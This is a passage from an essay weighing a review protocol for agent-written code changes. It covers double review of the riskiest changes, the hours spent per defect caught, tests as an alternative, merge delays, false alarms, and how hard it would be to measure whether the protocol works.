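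The benefit of focusing on the riskiest fifth depends on how well the team sorts its changes. If that fifth contained only 2 of the 10 defects, as it would with random sorting, finding each extra defect would take 278 hours wherever the team used its second reviewers. If it contained 9, the time would fall to 62 hours. Changing the time per review, or how much a second reviewer adds, would raise or lower all of these figures together without changing their order. To check its sorting, the team should record the risk level of every change whose defects escape review.

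A team with only 250 hours could still read the riskiest fifth twice if it left the safest 200 changes unread. If those 200 together contained half a defect on average, about 4.7 defects would escape, slightly fewer than with one reviewer per change. But leaving changes unread would be dangerous if someone were hiding defects on purpose, because they would soon learn which changes nobody reads.

### The case against the protocol

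Even when two people review everything, they miss four of the ten defects in this example, and the work takes more than 12 full-time people. Zietsman and Kleppmann would put much of that effort into specifications, tests or proofs instead.

They have a good argument, because a test runs on every later change, while a second review helps only once. Suppose 50 hours of writing tests prevented one serious defect every ten weeks for a year. That would be about 10 hours per defect, compared with 93 for a second review of risky changes. These numbers are invented too, but a team with weak tests for its payment code should probably improve those tests before it hires more reviewers.

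Tests can't replace all the reading, because someone has to notice when a requirement is missing, and they may notice only while reading the code. Osmani adds that review spreads knowledge of the system, and asks how an engineer will fix a failure at 2 a.m. if even the author can't explain the code.

Another objection is that specialist review would delay merges. Agent pull requests often merge within a few hours, but a specialist who reviews once a day would make many high-risk changes wait overnight while other agents keep building on the old code. Waiting can also do harm when a change fixes a security hole that attackers are already using. The team could merge such fixes after one review and have the specialist read them afterwards.

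Assigning two reviewers to every change would raise about 47 more false alarms a week, and authors who keep answering mistaken objections may stop taking objections seriously. Reviewers may also come to resent the protocol if they find its form tedious, as most radiologists found Berbaum and colleagues' checklist. If they fill in the form without thinking, it is worse than no form, because it makes an unread change look reviewed.

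It would also be hard to tell whether the protocol works. To show that second reviews of risky changes had cut escapes from 5.0 to 4.5 per 1,000, a team would need to follow about 250,000 changes with those reviews and 250,000 without. At 1,000 changes a week, that would take nearly ten years. A single team would have to rely on planted defects or pool its results with many other teams.
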